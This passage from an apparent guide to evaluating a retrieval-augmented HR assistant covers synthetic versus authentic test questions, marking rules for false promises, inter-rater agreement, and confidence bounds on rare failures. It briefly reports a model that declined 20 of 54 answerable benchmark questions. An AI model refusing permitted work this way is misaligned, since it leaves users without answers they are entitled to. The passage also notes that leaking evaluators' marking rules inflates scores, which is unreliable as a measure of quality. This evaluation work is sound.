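### Synthetic and authentic questions at a Warsaw faculty

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared generated questions with students' own questions before a launch. Their assistant, MiNIonek, answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships and procedures at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. They had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from 165 of the faculty's pages and documents. They also surveyed enrolled students for questions about their studies that they had recently needed answered. After removing duplicates, they had 322 authentic questions from 89 students.

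The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. The synthetic ones were full sentences, such as one about which administrative requirements apply to registering for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Timetable?" Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the synthetic ones, and internships came up more than four times as often in the synthetic questions as in the students'.

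Almost half of the authentic questions, 157 of 322, had no static source page. Some depended on live information or on the student's own situation, and others were too vague to match to a document. The generator wrote every synthetic question from a source page, so a team with only the synthetic set would have learned nothing about how the assistant declines a question or refers a student elsewhere.

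The other 165 authentic questions did have a source page, and Kucia and Gawlik used them to test three search configurations. Two searched by meaning alone, with different databases. The third, a hybrid, added keyword matching. They measured Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right page is among the first five results.

| Search configuration | Hit@5, synthetic | Hit@5, authentic | Seconds per question |
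|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, ChromaDB database | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Meaning, Qdrant database | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Meaning and keywords, Qdrant database | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

A team that relied on synthetic questions would choose the hybrid but gain nothing from it on authentic questions. The hybrid takes 1.7 times as long as search by meaning alone in the same database, and eight times as long as the fastest configuration. Kucia and Gawlik's explanation is that long generated questions contain far more words for keyword search to match than short authentic ones do.

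Kucia and Gawlik also say that the ranking inverts, but that overstates the result. Scores of 0.545 and 0.527 on 165 questions are 90 hits and 87, which is effectively a tie. The hybrid takes extra time and shows no gain, and that is enough to argue against it without an inversion. Oddly, the hybrid and the ChromaDB configuration have identical authentic scores, to three decimals, on all five retrieval measures they report. That may be a coincidence, but somebody should check it.

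The fall in scores is too large to be explained by chance in sampling. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions, matching the size of the authentic set, and the hybrid scored at least 0.824 on every sample. The fall persisted after they allowed for differences in subject, and it appeared in six of the seven largest categories that the two sets shared.

Even the scores on authentic questions may overstate how well the search works. Students' questions concentrated on a few pages, and the academic calendar alone accounted for a quarter of those that had a source. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have scored 0.545, the same as the best configuration. Nobody would know those five pages in advance, but the comparison shows that a respectable Hit@5 is weak evidence of good search when so many questions are about the same few pages.

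Kucia and Gawlik end with a checklist for use before launch:

1. Generate a synthetic set to check that the search works across the whole corpus.
2. Collect 50 to 100 authentic questions from intended users or people who can stand in for them.
3. Compare the two sets by subject, length, source pages, and the share of questions that the corpus can answer.
4. Choose the search method on the authentic questions, taking speed into account.
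5. Set rules for declining questions and for handing them to a person.

The study covers only one faculty and one generator on its default settings. Only one of the two annotators labelled each question, and both had helped assemble the corpus. The statistical tests treat the 322 questions as independent, which they are not, because they came from 89 people. Kucia and Gawlik also suspect that students kept their questions short because filling in a survey is a chore, and people talking to a real assistant may write more. The Wix figures show a gap in the same direction, so the direction is fairly secure, but I would not expect the gap to be the same size at an employer.

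### Which choices a synthetic set can settle

A synthetic set that makes every score too high could still rank competing versions correctly, which is often all a team needs. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested this on two public datasets based on Wikipedia and two from assistants in use at the software company Pega. For each dataset, they took 94 to 100 human questions, had GPT-4o generate 100 more from a sample of the documents, and ranked the same systems on both sets of questions.

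One experiment varied the retrieval settings. Three versions of the system fetched at most one, five or ten passages, and a fourth always fetched ten, however poor the match. The other experiment kept retrieval fixed and compared five language models for writing the answers (four on one dataset).

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1.

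The synthetic and human sets mostly ranked retrieval settings similarly. Agreement averaged 0.84 across the datasets when van Elburg and colleagues scored answers by BLEU, which measures shared wording with a reference answer, and 0.67 on two similar measures. Agreement on language models was erratic. It was negative for some combinations of dataset and measure, meaning that the synthetic set tended to rank higher the models that the human set ranked lower.

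Synthetic questions may work for comparing retrieval settings but not models because, when only retrieval changes, the same model writes every answer in much the same style, and extra passages tend to help with either kind of question. Different models write differently, so their scores depend more on what the questions require. Van Elburg and colleagues found the synthetic questions generally simpler and more specific, which makes a better model's advantage harder to detect. They also suspect that questions and reference answers written by GPT-4o favour GPT-4o.

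*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias in search systems. Systems built on GPT-4 did better on queries that GPT-4 had written, although synthetic and real queries ranked the systems in a reasonably similar order. The test had only 31 synthetic queries and 51 real ones.

In the Wix results, the ranking of models also differed between real and synthetic questions. With search by meaning, Claude 3.7 came second of four models for factual accuracy on real customer questions, at 0.82, but last on synthetic ones, at 0.83, because the other three models' scores rose by more. The gaps are small and GPT-4o marked the answers, but a team choosing a model would have drawn different conclusions from the two sets.

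Van Elburg and colleagues ranked very few systems, so they did not test for statistical significance. Four systems make only six pairs, so one swapped pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, and two random rankings of four systems would agree at least that well one time in six. The human sets are also an imperfect standard. At Pega, experts made the reference answers by editing the assistants' own replies, which may favour models that write like those assistants.

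Their good result for retrieval seems to conflict with the one from Warsaw, but the two studies tested different changes. Fetching more passages helps with both long and short questions, whereas keyword matching helps mainly with long ones. The personnel team can reasonably use synthetic questions to decide how many passages to fetch, but it should use authentic questions to choose the search method and the language model.

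### A first set of 100 questions

The personnel team should aim for about 120 authentic questions, half for the first set and half for the colleague who keeps the held-out set. The Warsaw students each supplied between three and four usable questions, so 35 employees could provide all 120, and fewer employees will be needed because some questions will come from tickets. The survey should go out in week 1. Tickets can fill most of the 40 places in week 2 while the replies come in.

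The team should put all of an employee's questions in the same half, because people repeat their own phrasing and concerns. It should leave spelling mistakes and missing punctuation as they are. It should count duplicates before merging them, since six people asking about carried-over leave is evidence of how often users will ask about it.

Forty synthetic questions then fill the gaps. Most should come from combinations of traits and should test conditions that employees are likely to overlook. The rest should come from policies that no authentic question covers.

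About 20 of the 100 questions should be unanswerable. Filice and colleagues left such questions out of their comparison because nobody can be sure that a large corpus contains no answer. With 300 documents, a specialist can check. The best unanswerable questions are about topics close to those a real policy covers, since an assistant is more likely to attempt an answer to "Can I carry leave over to my next employer?" than to a question about football. The marking rules should define an acceptable refusal.

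The set might be composed as follows. The traffic shares are invented, and a real team would estimate them from its tickets, search logs and survey.

| Group of questions | Authentic | Synthetic | Expected share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday and sickness | 16 | 6 | 33% |
| Expenses and travel | 12 | 6 | 20% |
| Parental leave | 6 | 14 | 5% |
| Notice, contracts and other policies | 11 | 9 | 12% |
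| Unanswerable: needs the employee's own records | 10 | 0 | 25% |
| Unanswerable: no policy covers it | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100% |

The team labels each item with its origin (ticket, search log, survey, staff, pilot, or a model working from documents or traits), its group, and the group's expected share of traffic. It also records details about the asker that affect the answer, such as country and length of service. The team should note the source of each share. If it estimates from tickets that 5% of questions concern parental leave, but estimates 12% from the survey, it should record both figures.

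Parental leave gets 20 of the 100 questions but only 5% of the expected traffic, because the team wants to see how the assistant fails on that subject. With the failure rates from the earlier example, 12% for parental leave and 0.4% for everything else, the assistant would give bad answers to an average of 2.7% of the questions in this set, but only 0.98% in traffic. The team therefore has to reweight the results before quoting a rate. The team can also use the origin labels to compare scores on synthetic and authentic questions about the same subject. If the assistant does much better on the synthetic ones, the team should trust the score on authentic questions and read the failures on those first.

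## Writing the marking rules and defining a bad answer

The personnel team has 100 questions and now has to use the policies to write down what would make an answer to each one right or wrong. Anthropic's suggested standard is that two experts who mark an answer separately should reach the same verdict.

### Two complete items

For each question, a specialist finds the passages that settle it, lists the facts an answer must contain and the statements it must not make, and decides whether the assistant should answer at all. The specialist also writes a reference answer and marks it against the item's rules. Anthropic recommends this step because it proves the item can be passed. The table shows the completed parental-leave item and a new item that is unanswerable.

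| Field | Answerable item | Unanswerable item |
|---|---|---|
| Question | I joined five months ago. Can I take paid parental leave now? | Can I carry leave over to my next employer? |
| Asker | Head office, permanent contract | Head office, permanent contract |
| Right response | Answer | Decline and refer |
| Source passages | Parental-leave policy: page 3, length of service; page 4, unpaid leave | None. A specialist searched all 300 documents for "carry over", "transfer" and "new employer". |
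| Near misses | The Lisbon office's policy, which asks for only three months' service | Annual-leave policy, page 2: five days carry over into the next year |
| Must contain | Paid leave starts after twelve months' service. The employee does not qualify yet. | The policies do not cover this. The personnel department can advise. |
| Optional | Unpaid leave is available now. | Carry-over applies between leave years. |
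| Must not state | Paid leave is available now. A manager can waive the service condition. | Leave transfers to a new employer, in full or up to five days. |
| Reference answer | Not yet. Paid parental leave starts after twelve months' service. You can take unpaid leave before then. | The policies don't cover moving leave to another employer. Please ask the personnel department. |
| Valid | From 1 January, no end date | From 1 January, no end date |

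Near misses are passages that the search is likely to return and that could mislead the model. Most of the forbidden statements come from these passages. For example, a model given the Lisbon policy will answer that this employee can go ahead. If two documents state the same rule, the item should list them as alternatives, so that finding either one is enough.

A language model can propose source passages, but a specialist should confirm them. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) used a test collection in which a model had decided which documents contained which facts. Judged against human assessment, about 69% of the model's links between facts and documents were right, and it found about 90% of the links it should have made.

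### Marking by required facts

The "must contain" row follows a 2003 method from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology scores many teams' systems on the same questions. An assessor reads the relevant documents and lists "nuggets", single facts that an answer should include. A nugget is "vital" if a good answer has to contain it and "okay" if it is only worth having. The assessor then reads each system's answer and marks every nugget as fully present, partly present or absent.

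The main score counts only vital nuggets that are fully present:

strict vital score = vital nuggets fully present ÷ all vital nuggets

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an answer about the effects of sport on society. Of three vital nuggets, the answer fully stated one, that athletes' pay is unequal and controversial. It partly stated the other two, which earn no credit, so it scores 1/3. By the same rule, an answer to the parental-leave question that gives the twelve-month condition but doesn't tell the employee that they don't qualify scores 1/2. Husain and Shankar prefer counting facts like this to rating accuracy from 1 to 5, because the count still shows gradual progress while each decision stays a yes or no.

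A nugget score measures only how many of the required facts an answer includes. An answer could state both required facts, falsely add that a manager can waive the service condition, and still score 100%. The team should therefore mark forbidden statements separately and never average that mark into the score for required facts.

Writing nuggets and matching them to answers by hand is slow, so TREC has tried giving both jobs to language models. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, compared the results on 45 sets of answers from the 2024 track. Across 36 questions, fully automatic scores ranked the systems much as human marking did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. When the systems were ranked on each question separately, the average tau was 0.49. It rose to 0.66 when people edited the nuggets and the model only matched them to answers. Editing took an assessor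 about an hour per question, compared with two and a half hours for writing nuggets from scratch.

The model's scores are less reliable than its ranking of systems. In 2024 the model was stricter than the assessors, marking 27% of the human-edited nuggets as fully present where they marked 36%. In 2025 a newer model was more lenient than the assessors. It gave higher scores to all 20 systems that Upadhyay and colleagues list with human marks, and the assessors' top system rose from 0.39 to 0.48. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap for the team's entry this year, which scored 0.461 on vital nuggets under manual assessment and 0.077 under automatic assessment. The nugget lists probably differed too, so matching may not explain the whole gap.

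The personnel specialists should write the required facts themselves, which takes minutes when a question needs only two or three facts. A model may then help rank versions of the assistant, but the team should not report the model's score as the share of facts that employees receive.

### The same question without its evidence

An evaluation set that rewards only correct answers encourages developers to build an assistant that always answers, while one that rewards only refusals has the opposite effect. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tested web search in its Claude app, so it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

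*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) gets both kinds of test from each question. The researchers wrote 54 questions in Japanese about invented companies and products, so that no model could answer from memory. With each question, the model received at least eight passages in random order, some containing the evidence and others related but useless. The researchers then asked all 54 questions again with the evidence removed, so that the right response was to decline. Six more items, with passages that contradicted each other or broke off partway, bring the total to 114. An English translation has the same structure.

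On the English version, Claude Sonnet 4 responded correctly to 58 of the 60 items with missing or faulty evidence, more than any other model. But it declined to answer 20 of the 54 questions for which it had the evidence. GPT-4.1 mini declined only one of those 54 but got 8 of the 60 wrong. These are 2025 models and the sample is small, but testing either model on only one of the two sets of questions would have given a misleading picture of it.

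The personnel team can copy the design by skipping the search and giving the model the passages, asking the parental-leave question once with the correct policy and the Lisbon policy, and once with the Lisbon policy alone. A third version could cut the passage off just before the twelve-month condition. The team should count the pair as passed only if the assistant answers correctly with the correct policy and declines without it, so that an assistant that always declines passes no pairs.

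In *LIT-RAGBench*, one question asked for a data capacity in gigabytes, and the marking rejected "500 MB" because the expected answer was "0.5 GB". If "a year" is as good an answer as "twelve months", the item should list both.

### Marking retrieval and the answer separately

The team should mark the retrieved passages as well as the answer. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the search missed the relevant passage or the model misread it, and the two problems need different fixes.

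| | Acceptable answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| All source passages retrieved | Nothing to repair | The model misread or ignored a passage |
| A source passage missing | The model declined, guessed correctly or used a passage that nobody had listed | Look at the search and at how the software cut the document |

The usual measure for the search is recall at k:

recall at k = source passages among the first k results ÷ all source passages for the item

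Suppose a part-time employee asks how much they would earn on parental leave. The answer requires three passages: the service condition, the rate of pay and the adjustment for part-timers. If the search ranks them first, fourth and eighth, recall at 5 is 2/3 and recall at 10 is 1. Hit@5, the measure from the Warsaw study, would count this as a success because a right page is among the first five. But if the assistant passes only the first five passages to the model, the model won't receive the part-time adjustment and may give the full-time pay. Unanswerable items have no source passages, so the team leaves them out of the average.

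A system can retrieve most of the relevant facts and still write poor answers. The documents that Irankhah and colleagues retrieved contained 91% of the nuggets by weight, with an okay nugget counting half, but their answers stated only 46% of the vital ones. They attributed the loss to the writing stage, which extracted facts one by one and did little to organise them. A team that had marked only the answers might have spent weeks trying to improve the search, even though it already worked.

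Citations can also have a separate mark. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a system gets credit for a fact only if the source it cites supports the sentence. This rule suits a personnel assistant, because a careful employee will follow the link before booking anything.

### Turning "undesirable" into a rule

Assessors' verdicts can depend on what the instructions ask them to judge. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports side-by-side human comparisons that included two of the team's systems. Assessors who judged each answer as a whole preferred the system built on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Assessors who worked from nuggets preferred the one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two groups judged different questions, so the instructions may explain only part of the reversal.

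"Avoid misleading employees about their entitlements" leaves each marker to decide what counts as misleading. The personnel department could write this instead:

> An answer is bad if it would lead an employee in the circumstances described to reasonably believe that they are entitled to money, leave or permission that current policies do not give them.

Markers answer yes or no. A single false promise makes the whole answer bad, even if the rest is correct. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a RAG toolkit for the programming language R, used a similar rule in its written annotation protocol. A reference statement with several parts failed if an important part lacked support. Annotators also had to go by the most literal evidence in front of them and not fill gaps from their own knowledge.

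Borderline examples matter as much as the definition. The answers below are replies to the employee with five months' service, unless the table gives a different question.

| Answer | Bad? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You should be fine to book it, but do check with personnel." | Yes | The advice to check does not withdraw the promise. |
| "You may qualify, depending on your length of service." | No | It promises nothing. It is incomplete, because it omits the twelve months. |
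| "Paid parental leave is 16 weeks at full pay." | Yes | In reply to "Can I take it now?", this reads as yes. |
| The same sentence, when the employee asked only how long paid leave lasts | No | Nothing in the question shows that the employee fails the condition. The answer is incomplete. |
| "You can't take any parental leave yet." | No | It is wrong about unpaid leave, but it denies an entitlement instead of inventing one. |

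The fourth verdict is debatable, because some people who ask how long leave lasts will have less than twelve months' service, and a cautious head of personnel might call the answer bad. Either decision is workable, but it affects the measured failure rate, so the department has to choose before anyone starts counting. Wrong denials fall outside this definition, but they also do harm, so the department should count them separately.

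Bad answers differ in how much damage they do, so each one also gets a severity level.

| Severity | If the employee acts on the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | They lose more than a week's pay or take a step they cannot undo | They start "paid" leave that turns out to be unpaid |
| Medium | They lose up to a week's pay | They pay for a hotel upgrade and the employer refuses the claim |
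| Low | They lose only time | They fill in a form for a benefit they cannot have |

Husain and Shankar object to rating scales because neighbouring points are hard to tell apart and markers tend to choose the middle. Defining the boundaries between levels in money makes that less likely here. Markers should decide whether an answer is bad before they choose its level, so that a disagreement over medium or high doesn't change the failure rate.

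### Why 98% agreement can mean very little

To find out whether the rule is clear, the team has both specialists mark the same answers separately and compares their marks. When bad answers are rare, raw agreement (the share of answers given the same verdict) is a poor measure of clarity, because it is usually high even if the specialists disagree about which answers are bad.

Suppose two specialists each mark the same 1,000 answers and each call 10 of them bad. The table shows two possible results.

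| | Both say bad | Only one says bad | Neither says bad | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | 2 | 16 | 982 | 98.4% | 0.19 |
| Clear rule | 8 | 4 | 988 | 99.6% | 0.80 |

With the unclear rule, the specialists disagree about 16 of the 18 answers that either of them called bad, yet their raw agreement is 98.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

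κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each specialist had assigned their bad marks at random. Each calls 1% of the answers bad, so pₑ is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9802. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For the unclear rule, it is (0.984 − 0.9802) ÷ 0.0198, or 0.19. Someone who passed every answer without reading it would agree with either specialist 99% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

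Rehman and colleagues compared a language model's marks with those of two human annotators on 175 statements drawn from answers about a social-media policy brief. The model agreed with the annotators 93% of the time about whether the source supported the statement, but kappa was −0.01. The annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. The model and the annotators seldom marked the same statements as unsupported.

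The paper also reports Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. AC1 was 0.93, which the paper describes as very strong agreement. That description is fair for the statements as a whole, but a team looking for rare failures can't rely on it, because AC1 would be 0.98 even for the unclear rule in the table.

Kappa is unstable when it is based on only a few answers. If the specialists with the clear rule had agreed on 7 bad answers instead of 8, kappa would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.70. The team should report the counts alongside kappa and test the rule on a batch with plenty of likely bad answers, such as replies from early versions of the assistant. The resulting kappa applies to that batch and not to everyday traffic, which is acceptable when the purpose is to check whether the rule is clear.

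### One expert or several

Husain and Shankar recommend a single decision-maker, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". One person can settle a doubtful case without a meeting and is more likely than a committee to treat similar cases alike. Similarly, Pradeep and colleagues report that at TREC 2024 the assessor who wrote a question's nuggets also matched them to the answers, so that each nugget kept its intended meaning.

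But nobody can detect a lone expert's mistakes from the marks. If the specialist misremembers the service condition as six months, their verdicts on that subject will be consistent, but some will be wrong. Whoever writes a rule will also struggle to judge whether it is clear, because they already know what they meant.

With two specialists, the team can have most of the benefits of both arrangements. Each specialist checks every item the other wrote. *LIT-RAGBench* used the same cross-checking and kept only items that passed two independent reviews. The specialists then mark the same 60 answers, about 20 of them likely to be bad, without discussing them until both have finished. Each disagreement that comes from the wording of the rules becomes a new borderline example. Once a fresh batch produces few disagreements, one specialist can mark alone and have the final say, while the other re-marks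 everything flagged as bad and a random tenth of the rest. Their criteria will still drift as new kinds of answer turn up, so they should repeat this joint marking every few months.

### Splits, versions and expiry dates

The developers may read everything in the development set, including its marking rules, and use it to repair the assistant. The held-out set's marking rules must stay as secret as its questions. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) shows how much access to the rules can raise scores. When researchers gave a RAG system the evaluators' own nuggets, its nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%, and with further filtering several of its scores reached 0.97 or more. The researchers do not regard these gains as real improvements. A developer who reads a failed item and pastes its required fact into the assistant's instructions can produce the same effect without meaning to cheat. For the same reason,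 different versions of one question, such as those with and without evidence, should stay in the same set.

Every score should include the version of the items, the version of the marking rules and the date of the policies in the corpus, for example "4 bad answers in 400; items 1.3, rules 2.0, policies of 1 March". A spelling correction changes only the second number in a version, while a change that could alter a verdict changes the first and means the old answers should be marked again.

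Items also go out of date. *NuggetIndex* (2026) describes a retrieval system that stores each fact with its status and the period when it is true, and an evaluation set can use the same two fields. Suppose the employer raises the service condition for paid parental leave from twelve months to eighteen on 1 April. The hash of the source passage no longer matches, so the item's status changes to "under review" and it drops out of the scores. A specialist ends the old item on 31 March and writes a new one that requires "eighteen months". The old figure moves to the list of forbidden statements, because an assistant that still retrieves the old document will wrongly tell employees with between twelve and eighteen months' service that they qualify.

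Someone has to be responsible for this work. At Anthropic, dedicated teams maintain the testing software, while subject experts and product teams write most of the items. At the employer, one of the personnel specialists would be the natural choice, because they will hear about policy changes before the engineers do.

Unanswerable items need the most attention because they have no source passage, and so no hash that would change when the documents do. If the employer publishes a policy on transferring leave between companies in its group, declining to answer a question about such transfers may become the wrong response. The owner should repeat the searches recorded in these items whenever a new document enters the corpus.

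## Choosing how many answers to test

Once the marking rules exist, the specialists test the assistant by marking a set of its answers and counting the bad ones. The personnel department wants to show that fewer than 1 answer in 100 contains a false promise. Showing this at 95% confidence takes at least 299 answers, and a test of exactly 299 is enough only if none of them contains a false promise.

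### The chance of a clean test

In the earlier example, the chance that 30 answers contained no false promise was 0.99³⁰. More generally, if a share p of all answers is bad, the chance that n answers are all acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians call this the binomial model. It assumes that the questions are a random sample of the traffic and that whether one answer is bad doesn't affect the chance that another is. The second assumption fails if, for instance, the team asks the assistant the same question five times and counts the results as five separate answers.

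If the system fails on 1% of answers, a test of 100 answers will include no failures 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is 0.37. The table gives this probability for other failure rates and test sizes.

| True failure rate | 30 answers | 100 answers | 300 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
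| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

Finding no failures in 100 answers is therefore weak evidence that an assistant meets the limit. An assistant that fails twice as often as permitted would still get this result about one time in eight.

### The rule of three

The table starts from a known failure rate, but the team has only a test result and wants to know which rates are compatible with it. After a clean test, the usual method is to rule out every rate that would have made a clean test unlikely, with "unlikely" meaning a chance below 5%. The upper bound U is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

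(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − U) = −2.996. For small U, ln(1 − U) is very close to −U, so U is about 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gives a slightly higher figure than the exact formula, so it is slightly conservative.

To find the necessary size, the team puts its limit in place of U and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − limit), rounded up

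For a limit of 1%, this gives 299 answers. Lonkar (2026) derives the same formula in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a lost minus sign can matter more than a page of misspelt words. Lonkar's result for a limit of 0.1% is 2,995. The last column below assumes that marking an answer takes three minutes.

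| Answers, none bad | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Marking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 1.5 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 3 hours |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 5 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 15 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 150 hours |

The personnel team planned a held-out set of about 60 authentic questions. Even a perfect result on it would be compatible with a failure rate of 4.9%, or nearly 1,000 false promises a month. If each employee supplies three or four usable questions, the team needs 75 to 100 employees to reach 299, or it needs to run a pilot. It can't add synthetic questions to reach that number, because they are not a sample of what employees ask.

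Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and describes how regulators have companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. The review also notes that the rule can assign a side effect a higher frequency than it really has. This happens when people read an upper bound as an estimate. A test of 60 answers with no bad ones is too small to exclude a 4.9% rate of bad answers, but it isn't evidence that the rate is that high.

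The 5% is also a convention. The general formula replaces 0.05 with whatever chance of error the tester will accept, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends it to medical researchers for its flexibility. At 90% confidence, the rule becomes 2.3/n, and the team needs 230 clean answers to show a rate below 1%. At 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6/n, and the team needs 459.

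"95% confidence" describes how the method performs over many tests. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, a test of 299 answers will find no failures at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular assistant's failure rate is below 1%. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how likely various rates were before the test.

### When the test finds bad answers

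Suppose the specialists mark 300 answers and find three false promises. The observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could be well above or below it.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, extends the reasoning behind the rule of three. Its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer bad answers in 300 would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which three or more would. The two chances add up to 5%, so this is a two-sided 95% interval. For 3 bad answers in 300, it runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 40 to 580 false promises a month. If the team cares only about the upper end, it can put the whole 5% at that end, which lowers the upper bound to 2.6%.

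Most people learn a simpler formula, which takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts a margin:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

If the test finds no bad answers, p̂ is 0, so the margin is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *SignalCount (2026)*, which presents a way to estimate how many records in a collection match a description, says such an interval "would claim a certainty the sample cannot support". It instead computes an upper bound at the 90% level, so that the screen can show "fewer than" a figure rather than zero. An evaluation report should likewise give "0 in 300, upper bound 1.0%" instead of "0%".

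The formula's margin is wrong because it uses the observed rate to work out how much results vary, and a rate of zero implies no variation. The Wilson interval corrects this. For each possible true rate, it works out how much results would vary at that rate, and it keeps the rates that are close enough to the observed one. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

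| Method, two-sided 95% | 0 bad in 300 | 3 bad in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.22% | 0.21% to 2.89% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% | 0.34% to 2.90% |
| Plus-or-minus formula | 0% to 0% | −0.13% to 2.13% |

The plus-or-minus formula can mislead even when it gives a plausible interval. For 1 bad answer in 300, the upper end of its interval is 0.99%, so a team might conclude that it had met the 1% target. The exact method gives an upper end of 1.84%.

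Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the formula is erratic. At a true rate of 0.5%, its nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from tests that find exactly one failure. The upper end of their interval is about 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.5% at 592 trials, so the interval no longer contains the true rate. At a true rate of 1%, the same drop comes between 295 and 296 trials, close to where a team following the rule of three would stop.

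The formula depends on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the formula works in small evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100% and, for each accuracy, simulated 200 tests of each size: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the test's own results, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals came close to 95% at every size.

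The shortfall of 2.5 points comes from simulations in which few models had accuracies close to 0% or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations with fixed accuracies, but tried none above 95%, which is a failure rate of 5%. The formula does far worse at a failure rate of 1%. With 100 answers, its interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of tests find no failures and produce an interval of zero width.

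Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals to Clopper-Pearson intervals, which they consider too cautious because their coverage is at least 95% and often higher. That is good advice for describing an assistant's accuracy, but the caution is useful when setting a release limit on rare failures. A one-sided 95% Wilson bound drops below 1% after 268 clean answers. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 6.8% chance of giving that many, which is more than the 5% risk the team agreed to.

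### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian methods do give a probability that the rate is below 1%. In exchange, the team has to state what it believed before the test, in the form of a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible rate. The convenient choice for counts of good and bad answers is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose average is a ÷ (a + b). After a test with k bad answers out of n, the updated belief is:

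Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

A Beta(1, 1) prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 300 clean answers, it becomes Beta(1, 301), which gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.99%. This figure is almost the same as the exact upper bound, but unlike that bound, it gives a probability for the rate itself, and that probability depends on the prior.

Other priors lead to other bounds from the same answers.

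| Prior | What it assumes | Bound after 30 clean answers | Bound after 300 clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | All rates equally likely | 9.2% | 0.99% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Rates near 0% or 100% more likely | 6.2% | 0.64% |
| Beta(1, 199) | A low rate, averaging 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.60% |
| Beta(2, 98) | A higher rate, averaging 2% | 3.6% | 1.18% |

The third prior is equivalent to adding 198 imaginary clean answers to Beta(1, 1). It puts the bound at 1.5% before any testing, and 30 real answers lower it only to 1.3%. Even after 300 answers, the priors still give different results on whether the assistant has met the target. An engineer who hopes to launch and a head of personnel who remembers the last failed project could each choose a prior in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

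A prior can be reasonable when it comes from knowledge of the problem. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Beta(0.5, 0.5) for each of 100 harmful prompts because they expected a model to refuse a given prompt nearly always or nearly never. They used Beta(1, 1) when comparing two models' answers because they had little idea which would win. Bowyer and colleagues used Beta(1, 1) throughout so that the data would determine the result. When they simulated models whose accuracies clustered together, this prior made the intervals too wide, but the excess width shrank quickly as the tests grew.

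The personnel team should use the Beta(1, 1) prior or the exact bound for the release decision. If it wants to count evidence from an earlier version, it should choose the prior before the test and also publish the result under Beta(1, 1).

### Passing a bad system or failing a good one

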